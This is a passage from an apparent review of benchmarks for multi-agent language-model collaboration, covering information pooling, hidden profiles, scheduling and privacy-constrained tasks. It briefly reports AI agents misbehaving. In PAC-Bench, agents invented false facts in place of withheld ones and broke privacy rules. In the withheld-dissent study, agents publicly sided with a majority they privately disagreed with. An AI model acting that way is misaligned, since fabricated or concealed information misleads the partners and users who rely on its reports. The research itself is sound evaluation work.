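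The turn limit is three times the number of pieces, so larger puzzles also allow more attempts. After each turn, the agents in this test learned which positions in their own answer were wrong. Bob could use this feedback to solve a puzzle without reading any messages, by shifting all the pieces along by one place each turn and remembering which ones were right. This takes at most one turn per piece. GPT-5 did not need the feedback on five-piece puzzles, since it also solved all of them without it. But a designer should remove the feedback, or also test a team that cannot exchange messages, before relying on the weaker models' scores.

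Irrelevant pieces were a bigger problem than extra relevant ones for some models. When Cadet and colleagues added ten irrelevant pieces to Alice's list in a five-piece puzzle, Claude 3.5 fell from 100% to 3.3% and GPT-OSS-120B to 63.3%, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 stayed at 100%. The effect can depend on which agent holds the irrelevant pieces. When they were added to Bob's list instead, Claude 3.5 still solved every puzzle. Bob only matches shapes to colours and can ignore the irrelevant pieces, but Alice has to work out which pieces belong before she can count positions.

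### Why accuracy collapses on some tasks and not others

A large team alone doesn't make accuracy collapse. On Silo-Bench's voting task, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 100% at every team size, including 100 agents, with each of the three ways of communicating. Yet it averaged 6.1% on a checksum task that needs almost the same messages. In both tasks, each agent can reduce its data to a short summary and send it to a collector.

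| Level I task | Average success | If one agent's data is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100.0% | The winner is usually the same |
| Does a pattern occur anywhere? | 99.6% | Still right unless the only match was there |
| Maximum | 93.3% | Still right unless the maximum was there |
| Average | 76.2% | The answer shifts slightly |
| Count of a word | 73.9% | Too low if the word was there |
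| Checksum | 6.1% | Almost always wrong |

The tasks at the top of the table can often be solved with some of the data missing. If the collector in a team of 100 misses five agents at random, it still finds the maximum 95% of the time. A high score on these tasks therefore doesn't show that the collector received all the facts.

Missing data can't fully explain the checksum failures, though, because the word count also needs a number from every agent that has the word, and DeepSeek-V3.1 got it right about three quarters of the time. The checksum uses XOR, which compares numbers in binary and gives a 1 in each position where an odd number of them have a 1. Models easily make mistakes when they do this in text over long lists. The difference between the two tasks supports Liu and colleagues' claim better than their partial-credit score does, because agents apparently can collect the data but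 then fail to calculate with it. But the same model might also fail the checksum when a single agent has all the data, and Liu and colleagues don't publish single-agent scores for each task.

Agents also scored zero on two Level II tasks at every team size. One is the moving average, where agents need only a few numbers from a neighbour. When even teams of two always fail, a designer should check the instructions and the answer key before attributing the failure to the team.

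In AsymPuzl, strong models avoid most of these problems. One message can carry all the missing information, and agents can copy it directly into the answer without doing any arithmetic. In HiddenBench, by contrast, the generator aims to make every private fact necessary, and agents don't know that their teammates have different information. In AgentsNet colouring, a single conflict invalidates the whole result, and neighbouring agents change their choices at the same time.

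The length of the answer can have a similar effect. In Silo-Bench's sorting task, every agent must output the whole sorted list, which gets longer as the team grows. If an agent places each number correctly 99% of the time, independently, it gets a list of 20 numbers right 82% of the time and a list of 500 less than 1% of the time. Asking for only the 50th number in the sorted list would keep the answer short at every team size.

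Silo-Bench's generator could also separate the effect of team size from that of the amount of data by keeping the total number of items fixed and shortening each agent's list as the team grows. The single agent would then face the same problem at every team size, so its score would vary only by chance. Any fall in the team's score beyond chance would come from dividing the data among more agents.

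## Finding where the information is lost

A coordination gap shows that a team did worse than a single agent with all the facts, but it doesn't show why. Suppose two teams each solve 40% of their tasks. Team A's agents share the decisive facts in 80% of their discussions and answer correctly in half of those. Team B's agents share them in only 50% of their discussions but answer correctly in 80% of those. Team A needs to get better at using the facts, and Team B at sharing them.

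Chu and Shen name three requirements for successful communication. Each can fail separately, and each needs its own test.

| Requirement | How it fails | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The permitted messages can't express what the team needs | Calculate how well a perfect reader could do with error-free messages of that kind |
| Selection | An agent has a needed fact but doesn't send it | Search the messages for the fact, or force the agent to send it and see whether the score rises |
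| Utilization | An agent receives the fact but misuses it | Give the same model every needed fact directly and see whether it answers correctly |

Running the tests in this order makes sense because an agent can't send a fact that the format has no room for, and we can't learn much about an agent's reasoning from a wrong answer if the agent never received the fact.

### Measuring what a message format leaves out

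Chu and Shen score predictions by log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Giving the right outcome 100% costs nothing, and giving it 50% costs log 2, or about 0.69. With any given information, the lowest average loss that a perfect forecaster can reach is the conditional entropy of the answer. The reporting loss is the difference between two such minimums:

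$$\Delta_P = H(Y \mid S, P^*) - H(Y \mid S, U).$$

Here $S$ is the shared information, $U$ is all the private evidence, and $P^*$ is the list of probabilities that the agents would report if each reasoned perfectly from what it knows. If $\Delta_P$ is zero, sharing the probabilities is as good as sharing the evidence. If it is positive, even agents that reason perfectly lose information by sending only probabilities.

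In the connector example, both agents always report 50%, so a reader of their reports still has an uncertainty of log 2, while a reader who knows both connector types has none. The reporting loss is log 2 − 0 = log 2, or one bit, which is all the information the team needed.

By contrast, when the sensors are independent, reporting probabilities loses no information. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be faulty or fine. A shared inspection that is right 75% of the time indicates a fault, which makes the odds of a fault 3 to 1. Three agents each also read a private sensor that is right 70% of the time, and two of the three sensors indicate a fault. After combining the inspection with their own sensors, those two agents report odds of 7 to 1, and the third reports 9 to 7. Multiplying the three odds gives 63 to 1, but this counts the shared inspection three times. Dividing by 3 twice removes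 the extra copies and leaves odds of 7 to 1, or 87.5%, which is the correct probability given all the evidence. A plain average of the three probabilities would give 77%.

The test used two sizes of Qwen3.5, with 9 and 27 billion parameters. On the sensor task, both models reported exact probabilities, and the corrected multiplication recovered the right answer in all 32 cases. A harder connector task also required the delivered product to meet the order's requirements for capacity and temperature. On this task, combining probabilities gave 44 correct answers out of 60 (73%), and sending the specifications gave 60 out of 60. Always answering "incompatible" would do about as well as combining probabilities, with about 72% correct, because only 18 of the 64 possible combinations are compatible.

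In another task, the reporting loss could be set anywhere from 0 to log 2. For the larger Qwen model, the measured penalty for sending probabilities stayed within 0.02 of the calculated loss in all nine settings. The smaller model's penalty often deviated much more, because the model made mistakes both in its probabilities and when it read the full evidence. The calculation therefore predicts a team's loss well only if the model makes few mistakes of its own.

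### Sending the whole table or asking first

The lookup task tests whether agents can select the relevant information. One agent has a manual that lists whether a machine needs service for each of $K$ error codes. Another agent knows which code appeared. If the agent with the manual has to speak first, it doesn't yet know which entry matters, so it needs a number of bits proportional to $K$ to cover every code reliably. If the other agent first names the code, the question takes about $\log_2 K$ bits and the reply takes one. For 64 codes, the total is 7 bits instead of about 64.

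Chu and Shen generated 50 manuals with 16 entries and 50 with 64 entries, and limited the messages to 64 tokens per case. When the manual's holder spoke first, a program sent seven entries, the most that would fit. A final reader, the same Qwen model, then gave the answer. These are the results for the larger model.

| Entries in the manual | What the reader received | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 16 or 64 | Seven entries | 74 of 100 |
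| 16 or 64 | The requested entry, after a question | 100 of 100 |
| 16 or 64 | The whole manual in a compact code | 50 of 50 |
| 1,024 | The whole manual in a compact code | 22 of 25 |
| 1,024 | The same, with more room for reasoning | 25 of 25 |
| 1,024 | The requested entry, after a question | 25 of 25 |

The score of 74 understates the advantage of asking. The seven entries included the requested one in only 29 of the 100 cases, so at least 45 of the correct answers were guesses. Guesses are often right because half of the entries in every manual are "yes".

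In a control where every agent could see the code from the start, both methods scored 100 out of 100. Asking first therefore helped only because the agent with the manual couldn't otherwise tell what to send.

The advantage also disappeared when a program wrote the manual in hexadecimal, where one character stores four yes-or-no entries. A manual with 64 entries then takes 16 characters, which fits within 64 tokens. If agents do better by asking, a designer should check whether a shorter way of writing the facts would work just as well.

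The compact code is harder to read, though. To look up entry 700 of 1,024, the reader must find the 175th character in a string of 256 and then work out the last of its four entries. Given the complete manual and up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning, the model got 3 of 25 cases wrong. With the same prompts and up to 32,768 tokens, it got all 25 right. A difference this small could be chance, but the three failures can't be due to missing information.

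With the largest manuals and the smaller reasoning allowance, asking first needed only 28 tokens of messages per case, against 244 for the compact code. But the models used about eight times as many tokens in total, because three of them had to run instead of one.

### What the messages contained

Checking whether an agent sent a fact is hard in ordinary conversation, because agents paraphrase and hint. Chu and Shen avoid this problem by numbering the facts. The agents choose numbers, and a program copies the corresponding facts into the message, so the researchers know which facts the recipient received.

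In the 60 connector cases, the larger Qwen model gave 7 wrong answers after a discussion in which agents took turns speaking. In all 7, the reader lacked a fact it needed, and the same model answered correctly when it had all the facts. These are selection failures by the definitions above, but the rules of the discussion caused them. The first speaker was limited to 21 tokens and told to send at most two facts, although its three relevant facts would have fit in 19 tokens. When agents chose their facts separately and had 32 tokens each, the team got all 60 right.

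Some missing facts do no harm. The order's temperature requirement was missing from 40 of the 60 discussions, but a mismatched connector is enough to rule out a product whatever its temperature rating. Counting only missing facts would overestimate how many failures they cause.

A small model from another family, Gemma-4-E4B, failed in a different way. It did no better when it asked first than when it received a few entries (35 versus 37 correct out of 50). According to the log, this was because the agent that knew the error code left it out in 32 of the 50 cases. Gemma answered correctly in all 16 cases where both the code and the right entry reached the reader. Without the log, one might conclude that asking questions doesn't help this model.

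The smaller Qwen model also sometimes left out the code, which caused all 18 of its errors in the lookup discussions and question-and-reply runs. In 17 of them, the reader reported complete confidence in its wrong answer, so its confidence would not have revealed that something was missing.

### Prompts and dissenters on three HiddenBench tasks

Agents could score low on a hidden profile because they never mention their private facts or because they ignore the facts that others share. Li and colleagues tried to find out which by changing one part of the discussion at a time. They used two sets of tasks, whose results should not be mixed.

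The prompt tests used only GPT-4.1 and the three handwritten tasks. Without special instructions, teams scored 23.3%, and a single agent with all the facts scored 73.3%.

| Instruction to the agents | Share choosing correctly |
|---|---|
| Be cooperative | 20.0% |
| Be very cooperative | 24.2% |
| Reason step by step | 22.2% |
| Be confrontational | 1.7% |
| Be very confrontational | 25.8% |
| Your information differs from the others' | 36.7% |
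| Share everything you have | 46.7% |

Changing the tone of the discussion mostly didn't help. Very confrontational agents did slightly better than the baseline on average, but no team reached a correct majority. The two instructions about information, discussed earlier, helped more but left a gap.

Part of the remaining gap may come from another line in the prompt, which limits each reply to one or two sentences. In the evacuation task, every agent has eight facts. Sharing them all takes several turns, and the agent isn't told which one is new to the others.

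The researchers also told some members of a four-agent team to argue against the rest, which can break up a premature agreement. One dissenter raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3% to 49.2%, but more dissenters helped less. GPT-5-mini's teams got no tasks right without dissenters and 36.1% right with two or three. But Gemini-2.5-Flash's score fell from 88.9% to 30.6% with a single dissenter. The score appears to include the dissenter's own vote, which could account for at most 25 points of that drop. The rest must come from the other three agents, so dissent can also lead a team to abandon a good answer.

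### Forcing agents to disclose

The more direct tests used 18 tasks, the three handwritten ones and 15 drawn at random. In the forced-disclosure condition, a program adds everything an agent knows to its first message. In another condition, an extra agent follows each round with a summary of what the others have said. The two-stage discussion is the fixed procedure described earlier, in which agents share facts and doubts before they vote.

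| Condition | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Summarising agent | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two-stage discussion | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Forced disclosure | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Li and colleagues conclude that agents can combine the facts once they have them, and that they fail because facts go unshared. This is convincing for GPT-4.1, which is nearly always right when disclosure is forced, even though it still has to do all the same reasoning.

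Gemini's accuracy rose from 17.3% to 71.3% when a summarising agent was added. A summary can't contain a fact that nobody has stated, so if the summaries caused the gain, either the agents had overlooked many facts already mentioned, or reading a summary prompted them to add what was missing. The published scores don't show which explanation is right, but counting the private facts mentioned in each discussion, with and without the summaries, would.

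The oddly low scores for free discussion are also inconsistent with the three-task results. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite scored 66.7% on the three handwritten tasks, so its average over all 18 should be at least 11%, even if it scored zero on the other 15. The published figure is 4.3%. The two sets of runs probably used different settings, so a score from one set can't be subtracted from a score from the other.

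Forced disclosure works on HiddenBench because each agent has only a few short facts. With long documents, disclosing everything would be impractical, so the requests would have to be selective. Babu and colleagues use a controller to choose them, a program that follows the discussion and decides the next step. After each message, every agent reports a probability for each answer. The controller can then prompt an agent to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or state a fact that no agent has mentioned. It sends requests for new facts to the agent that has spoken least. If the agents' average probability for one answer exceeds 70% early on and the last message added little evidence, the controller treats the agreement as premature.

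On HiddenBench-style tasks with 12 models, this system was more accurate than free discussion or a fixed speaking order. It sometimes beat a baseline in which every agent saw all the evidence. Some of the gain may come from extra computation, because the system checks a proposed step by trying the alternatives and comparing the discussions that follow.

### Agents that hide their disagreement

Besides facts, an agent can fail to share its opinion that the majority is wrong. Mansuri and colleagues studied this with a hiring task for five agents, in which the better candidate is the one with more positive findings. The shared briefing has three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. A typical agent privately holds one more for the weaker candidate and two more for the stronger, so it sees four for the weaker and three for the stronger and prefers the weaker. Five such agents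 together have 8 findings for the weaker candidate and 11 for the stronger.

In each of three rounds, every agent publishes a recommendation and may reveal one of its findings. In a separate call, the researchers ask it for an answer that nobody else will see. By comparing public and private answers, they estimate three rates:

- The withholding rate $c$ is how often an agent that privately disagreed with the majority publicly sides with it.
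- The internalization rate $a$ is how often the agent's private answer then changes too.
- The net correction rate $\gamma$ is how much more often agents who see disagreement change from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

Now take a team in which nearly everybody is wrong. In their model, the small share of agents with the right answer is multiplied in each round by

$$1 - ca + (1 - c)\gamma.$$

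The term $ca$ is what the minority loses when its members go along with the majority and come to believe it. The term $(1-c)\gamma$ is what it gains when they speak up. The minority grows only if $c$ is below a critical value:

$$c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}.$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.6$, the critical withholding rate is about 55%. The correct minority grows by 16% per round if agents withhold their disagreement 40% of the time, and shrinks by 17% per round if they withhold it 70% of the time.

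Tests with nine models largely fit this. Asking agents to value cohesion raised the withholding rate, and asking them to be honest lowered it. The further a team's withholding rate was above the critical value, the less the team gained from discussion. The same pattern appeared on HiddenBench and a set of medical diagnoses, but was unclear on a set of multi-step questions.

The researchers then controlled the public answers of four models. When a program replaced every public answer with the majority's, discussion brought almost no gain. When it published every agent's private answer, only GPT-4o-mini improved. The other three, including Gemini-3.8-Flash, already gave the same answers in public as in private, so hidden disagreement can't be what limits the team's performance with these newer models.

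The term "withholding" is somewhat misleading because the count includes agents that changed their minds between two rounds, perhaps after seeing new evidence. In models that reason before they answer, the private answer had usually moved to the majority's side too.

These models did hold back evidence. Mansuri and colleagues measured how often the revealed findings were enough to determine the right answer, and how often the team then got it right. Team accuracy is roughly the product of the two rates, as in the example of Teams A and B. GPT-4o-mini's teams revealed enough evidence more often than the reasoning models did, but used it less well. The reasoning models tended to reveal findings that supported their own choice, which was usually wrong at first. Stasser and Titus suspected the same habit in the students they studied.

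On the hiring panel, all six models tested gained more from discussion when reasoning was turned off or set to its lowest level. In the lookup task, more room for reasoning removed the last errors, but the reader there had a complete message and only needed to decode it. Agents on the hiring panel had to choose which evidence to reveal, and reasoning from an incomplete set of findings can make a wrong first impression more persuasive.

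Agents in the mathematical model react only to one another's opinions, not to evidence. The model underestimates how often teams recover from a wrong majority, which happens when private findings become public. Publishing decisive facts may therefore matter more than publishing disagreement.

### Good messages and poor teamwork

In *CRAFT*, Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy (2026) examined individual messages and found that good ones don't guarantee a good result. Three agents called Directors each see one wall of a target structure made of coloured blocks. A fourth, the Builder, sees only what it has built so far. In each of 20 turns, one to three Directors speak, and the Builder then places or removes one block.

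The researchers tested 15 models as Directors and always used GPT-4o-mini as the Builder. Another copy of GPT-4o-mini judged whether each Director's private reasoning correctly identified a missing block, whether each public message added anything new, and whether a sensible Builder could find a correct move from all the messages in a turn. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Average score | Seven proprietary models | Eight open models |
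|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning | 0.829 | 0.658 |
| Individual messages | 0.642 | 0.502 |
| Progress on the structure | 0.387 | 0.525 |

The proprietary models reasoned and wrote better but built less, except for Gemini-3-Flash, which had the highest progress score, 0.675. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.285, while Mistral-7B, a small and old model, scored 0.631. Scores for individual reasoning and messages were nearly the same whether or not the Builder made a recommended move that turn. Only the score for the messages taken together was clearly lower when the Builder failed to make one.

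Nath and colleagues trace much of the problem to removals. Directors that used their own view well noticed more apparent errors and asked the Builder to remove blocks, and three Directors could each ask for a different block to be removed. With GPT-4.1-Mini as Director, 46% of turns were removals, although only about 8% should have been. Every unnecessary removal uses up a turn, and usually another to put the block back. Across the 15 models, excess removals account for 61% of the variation in progress.

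But the design may exaggerate the contrast. To keep the Builder's own mistakes out of the results, the program gives it a list of up to five moves that bring the structure closer to the target. A Builder that ignored the Directors and picked any move from this list would make progress on every turn. Vague messages might do less damage than precise ones, because they leave the Builder to follow the list. Running the game with silent Directors would show how much of the weaker models' success comes from the list. The Builder also sees only the current turn's messages, so a Director can't rely on anything it said earlier. No human checked the judge's scores.

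Even so, a designer should judge the messages of a turn together as well as separately, because three messages can each be accurate and new to the reader and still contain incompatible requests.

### Failure to disclose or failure to integrate

Li and colleagues say that agents fail to bring out the facts, while Liu and colleagues say that agents in Silo-Bench exchange the facts but fail to combine them. Both claims can be true, because the tasks are difficult in different ways.

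| Feature of the task | HiddenBench | Silo-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Do agents know that others lack their facts? | No | Yes |
| Do an agent's own facts suggest an answer? | Yes, usually a wrong one | Usually not a complete one |
| How much must each agent pass on? | One or two sentences | A number, or a long list |
| What remains to be done with all the facts? | A few simple inferences | Sometimes a long calculation without tools |

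Agents are likely to withhold facts when they have no sign that the others lack those facts and when they already have an answer that seems right. They are likely to fail at combining facts when there is a lot of data and the calculation is error-prone. A designer can produce either failure through the choice of task, so a benchmark with only one of these kinds of task can't show which failure is more common in general. The evidence for the two failures also differs in quality. Experiments have tested withholding by forcing agents to disclose their facts and observing that the score rises, while much of the evidence for failed integration comes from the partial-credit scores discussed earlier.

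The strength of a single clue also matters. In the study of withheld dissent, agents sided with the majority least often on HiddenBench, where each private clue rules out an option and so gives its holder a clear reason to object. They sided with the majority most often on the medical diagnoses, where most private clues were neutral and even the crucial one was weak compared with the shared description of the case. The study's prompts also told agents that each of them had private information. Li and colleagues deliberately left this statement out, so the study's HiddenBench results are for an easier version of the task.

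Restricted channels add another difficulty. In Sanzaru, agents first have to establish a way to convey a fact in a form their teammate can receive. Li, An and Du attributed about 60% of the lost games to communication.

The diagnosis can also differ between models on the same task. On HiddenBench, GPT-4.1 was right 92.6% of the time after forced disclosure, so it had little trouble integrating the facts. Qwen2.5-7B chose correctly in only about 70% of cases when Imel and colleagues gave it notes containing every fact. When they let agents talk freely, a model that read the complete transcript did worse than one that read nothing, so the discussion in those teams was misleading. A team built on such a model would need help with both disclosure and integration, since fixing disclosure alone would still leave it wrong in almost a third of cases.

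## Checking whether the results hold for newer models and real work

A benchmark score applies to the models tested, under the settings used. The table shows when each of the main benchmarks first appeared and the newest or strongest models its designers tried.

| Benchmark | First published | Newest or strongest models tested |
|---|---|---|
| InformativeBench | June 2024 | GPT-4, Claude Sonnet (spring 2024) |
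| PeopleJoin | February 2025 | GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o |
| HiddenBench | May 2025 | Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning |
| AgentsNet | 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Half-map mazes (Davidson and colleagues) | November 2025 | GPT-5, o3, Gemini-2.5-Pro |
| Silo-Bench | March 2026 | DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B |
| PAC-Bench | April 2026 | GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| CalBench | May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
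| Sanzaru | October 2026 | Gemini-3.8-Flash, GPT-5.6-Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 |

As of early December 2026, the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. None of them is in the table, and Fable 5.2 and Astra came out in November, after all of these benchmarks. There also seem to be no published HiddenBench results for any of the three, so we don't know how well teams of the best models pool their facts.

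The strongest recent model with HiddenBench results is probably DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which Babu and colleagues tested in August 2026. Its agents chose correctly in 7.7% of runs before discussion and in 43.1% after speaking in a fixed order. Agents given all the facts reached 95.4% without discussion. A year earlier, Gemini-2.5-Pro teams scored 67.1%, about 20 points more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro when counting individual votes in both studies. The two studies ran their discussions differently, but newer models don't always make better teams.

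Babu and colleagues tested several sizes of Qwen3 and found that larger models didn't close the gap between team accuracy and accuracy with all the facts. From 14 to 235 billion parameters, accuracy with all the facts rose from 77.4% to 86.2%, while team accuracy rose only from 26.7% to 29.2%. The relative coordination cost was 0.66 at both sizes. Newer models differ from older ones in their training as well as their size, so we can't use this trend to predict what Fable 5.2 or Astra would score.

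DeepSeek-V4-Pro got every task right when a simple rule-based program decided who spoke next and what to ask them. It also did so in a version that skipped the resource-intensive comparison of alternative next steps. The low team score was therefore specific to one way of running the discussion.

### How much the settings matter

Sanzaru gives the clearest example. To save money, Li, An and Du first ran Qwen-3.8-Flash without hidden reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it answers. When they reran it with reasoning of unlimited length, the model's success rate rose from 20.4% to 59.7%, which would move it from last place to third.

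The main runs allowed at most 8,000 tokens per response, so some of the improvement may come from the higher limit. Li, An and Du did not test every model under both limits. Claude-Sonnet-5 also ran without hidden reasoning, and its 29% result may be far below what it can do.

Other researchers made similar savings. Wang and colleagues also turned off hidden reasoning, as did Imel and colleagues for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The only OpenAI model Zou and colleagues tested in CalBench was the small GPT-5.4 Mini. Their API cost estimates add up to about $367 for all 270 games, more than half of it for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Flagship models would cost more, but many research groups should be able to afford a rerun at that scale.

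Mansuri and colleagues found in their hiring task that more reasoning doesn't always help a team. A designer therefore can't correct an old score by adding a few points for reasoning, and has to run both reasoning settings.

These choices matter when researchers generalise from their results. Liu and colleagues conclude from Silo-Bench that "current LLMs cannot reliably coordinate under information silos", but they tested three open models from 2025. Babu and colleagues say one of their experiments used frontier API models, but it used GPT-4.1-mini and Claude-3-Haiku, two small models that were old by August 2026. A more accurate claim would name the models, the reasoning setting and the discussion rules.

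To compare model generations fairly, a designer should test the old and new models under the same conditions. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) does this for single models, comparing Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, with the same prompts, supporting software and computing budgets. A team benchmark would also need each model's full-information baseline.

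Li and colleagues have released HiddenBench publicly, so newer models may also have been trained on its tasks. Anyone who runs it on a new model should first repeat the test with no facts.

### PeopleJoin: asking the right colleagues

Most of the benchmarks so far use puzzles or invented decisions. PeopleJoin is closer to office work, because the agent has to question the right colleagues. Across its 500 questions, the best agent that Jhamtani and colleagues tested contacted 89% of the people it needed, but about four in ten of the people it contacted weren't needed. It exchanged an average of 9.0 messages per question, compared with 7 for an ideal agent and 11.4 for sending the user's question to everyone. Extra messages would take up colleagues' time in a real office, so a designer should report them alongside accuracy.

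Some of the agent's failures would also do more harm than others. In 30% of the 40 failures that Jhamtani and colleagues read, the agent missed someone relevant and gave a wrong answer. In another 20%, it missed someone but told the user that it couldn't get all the information. Both can score zero, but the user is much more likely to act on the wrong answer.

In a second set of 200 tasks, the agent has to write a summary from news articles that colleagues hold. A language model rated the GPT-4-turbo agent's summaries about 4 out of 5 for relevance, consistency and coherence. Of 40 weak results, 38% came from the agent failing to ask a follow-up question when one colleague had several articles on the topic. In another 38%, a colleague's comment distracted the agent, and it ended the conversation early or lost track of its goal.

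Language models played all the colleagues in these tests, and real people might respond differently. To check this, Jhamtani et al. had a person play one of the colleagues the agent needed to contact on 100 of the questions. The agent scored 50 with the person and 44 with only simulated colleagues, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People wrote slightly longer replies and asked more clarifying questions than the simulated colleagues did.

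The human participants had the right document in front of them and were told to behave as respectful colleagues. Real colleagues may be busy, reply the next day or forget. PeopleJoin leaves out these delays, as well as group chats.

The models are old, but newer ones have not solved the hardest questions. In Feng's 2026 experiments, agents still correctly answered fewer than half of the questions that required joining two owners' tables. Those experiments used mid-sized and low-cost models, so the best models might do better.

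### CalBench: language models against simple scheduling programs

CalBench, the meeting-scheduling benchmark, has 90 tasks. In half of them, every errand is equally disruptive to move, and in the other half the disruption varies from 1 to 3.

Zou and colleagues compare the language models with the exact solver and with four simple programs that exchange messages under fixed rules. The invented example below shows how two of those programs work. Each number is the penalty for that person of clearing a slot.

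| Slot | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | Blocked | Impossible |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the full-cost program, Ben and Chloe send Ana their whole column. Ana's program adds up the rows and picks slot 3, at a cost of 1. In the yes-or-no program, Ana's side proposes one slot at a time and the others answer only whether it could work for them. Chloe rejects slot 1 and everyone accepts slot 2, so the program stops at a cost of 3. The yes-or-no program reveals less information but can't find the lower-cost slot 3.

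The other two programs send a graded score for each slot on offer. One makes broad offers, and the other makes narrow ones to protect privacy. The table gives the share of meetings scheduled and, for the tasks with varied costs, the average avoidable disruption per agent in each game.

| Method | Scheduled, equal costs | Scheduled, varied costs | Avoidable disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full costs | 100% | 100% | 0.32 |
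| Scores, broad offers | 100% | 99.1% | 0.46 |
| Scores, narrow offers | 45.8% | 48.9% | 2.08 |
| Yes or no | 62.2% | 63.1% | 3.64 |
| Seven language models | 77–93% | 77–84% | 0.24–1.49 |

The full-cost program schedules every meeting with two messages per participant, while the language models send about three or four and still fail to schedule some meetings. The program causes some avoidable disruption because it treats earlier meetings as fixed and considers only the current one. Llama 4 Maverick has the lowest figure among the language models, 0.24, but this isn't directly comparable because it covers only the 77% of meetings that were scheduled.

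The language models' instructions forbade them to share their cost functions and told them to describe difficulty only in words, while the full-cost program sends every cost as a number. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that the models are worse schedulers than a few lines of code. The yes-or-no program, which also keeps costs private, scheduled fewer meetings than any of the language models. Letting the models share their costs in another run would show how much of their shortfall comes from the privacy rules.

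The paper also describes its teams inconsistently. The main text says the games combined several models, but an appendix describes all five agents in a game as copies of the same model. The main text must be right, because the cost records list four models in each of the 270 games.

To measure privacy, Zou and colleagues assume that an agent initially gives each slot in another agent's calendar a 50% chance of being occupied. After each meeting, they ask how its beliefs have changed. If it now gives an occupied slot a 90% chance, that counts as a leak of 0.4, and they add up the leaks over all the slots. They count only changes towards the truth and regard the total as a lower bound on leakage. A separate model that read the messages found more leakage.

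When costs varied, GPT-5.4 Mini leaked little (4.60) but had the most avoidable disruption. Only 6.3% of its messages that were examined mentioned its own costs or constraints, compared with 29.2% for the other models, so its partners had little information when they chose a slot. Privacy alone doesn't explain the disruption, because Llama 4 Maverick leaked even less (3.49) and had the least avoidable disruption. DeepSeek V4 Pro leaked much more than either (15.27). None of the agents revealed the private reason for an appointment, such as a visit to a clinic.

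CalBench gives each agent exact costs for moving events, which a scheduling program can use easily. Real calendar owners rarely put a number on moving lunch with a friend. An assistant that could turn such preferences into numbers might do best to leave the scheduling to a program, but CalBench doesn't test whether assistants can produce those numbers.

### PAC-Bench: finishing the task without revealing secrets

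*PAC-BENCH* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of agents that work for different owners. Each of its 100 scenarios gives both agents private memories, explicit privacy rules and a shared goal, usually to produce something such as a table or document. The agents have 20 turns. In one scenario, a logistics company is looking for an e-commerce partner but may not disclose its existing contracts.

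A task counts as complete only if it meets every requirement, and as private only if neither agent breaks a rule. Language models make most of these judgements. Each of four models started conversations with all four as partners, including itself, and the table averages the results over the partners.

| Model that starts | Complete, no privacy rules | Complete, with rules | Private | Complete and private |
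|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 81.8% | 71.3% | 74.0% | 54.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.0% | 41.3% | 71.0% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.8% | 33.3% | 67.5% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.3% | 46.3% | 69.5% | 18.5% |

The results from Park, Kim and colleagues do not clearly support their conclusion that privacy rules substantially degrade collaboration. With the rules, completion fell by about 10 points for GPT-5.1 and Claude but rose for Llama and Qwen. The average across all four models fell only from 51% to 48%. The much lower figures in the last column partly reflect a stricter test, since agents in the runs without rules had no secrets to keep.

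The baseline is also ambiguous. In the text, it is two agents that share everything freely, but in a table caption, it is the starting model working alone. If the caption is right, the comparison mixes the effect of privacy rules with the effect of having a partner.

In the last column, about a quarter of the tasks completed when GPT-5.1 started involved a broken privacy rule, compared with about 60% when Qwen started. Completion rates alone don't show this difference. The Qwen figure is uncertain because one of its results can't be right. When Qwen started with GPT-5.1 as its partner, 64 of 100 runs were complete and 71 were private, so at least 35 must have been both, but the published number is 30.

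The starting model affected the result more than its partner did, though a good partner helped a lot. Llama completed 19% of the tasks with a copy of itself and 55% with GPT-5.1. Instructing the second agent to structure the discussion didn't reliably help. The score for complete and private tasks fell by 7.5 points with GPT-5.1 and rose by 5 with Qwen.

Agents broke privacy rules mostly in their early messages. About three quarters of the worst-rated messages were among an agent's first three. Other agents were so vague that their partners kept asking for clarification, much as happened when the InformativeBench agents wrote "somebody" in place of a name. In 41% of the sampled task failures, an agent that could not share a fact made up a false one. This is probably the most dangerous outcome, because a partner can ask again after a vague answer but has no reason to question a false answer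 that sounds plausible.

Without explicit instructions, the share of private runs fell by 14.3 points. Asking agents to reason step by step about privacy made almost no difference.

### Why not put all the facts in one place?

A designer of a real system might ask why the facts should be split among agents at all, when one agent with all the facts does so much better.

If one organisation owns the data, is allowed to combine it and can fit it into one prompt, splitting it among agents usually adds a source of error for no benefit. The facts of a HiddenBench task fit on a page, and the two halves of a maze fit in one message, so one agent could be given all of it. These benchmarks are useful for studying communication, but they don't justify building a team of agents.

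PeopleJoin's organisations began as ordinary databases. A company with such databases should probably keep the tables together and let one agent query them. An agent needs to ask colleagues when the knowledge isn't written down, such as why a customer cancelled. PeopleJoin's simulated colleagues know only their documents and a few facts about who holds which information, so the benchmark tests how agents gather unwritten knowledge only indirectly.

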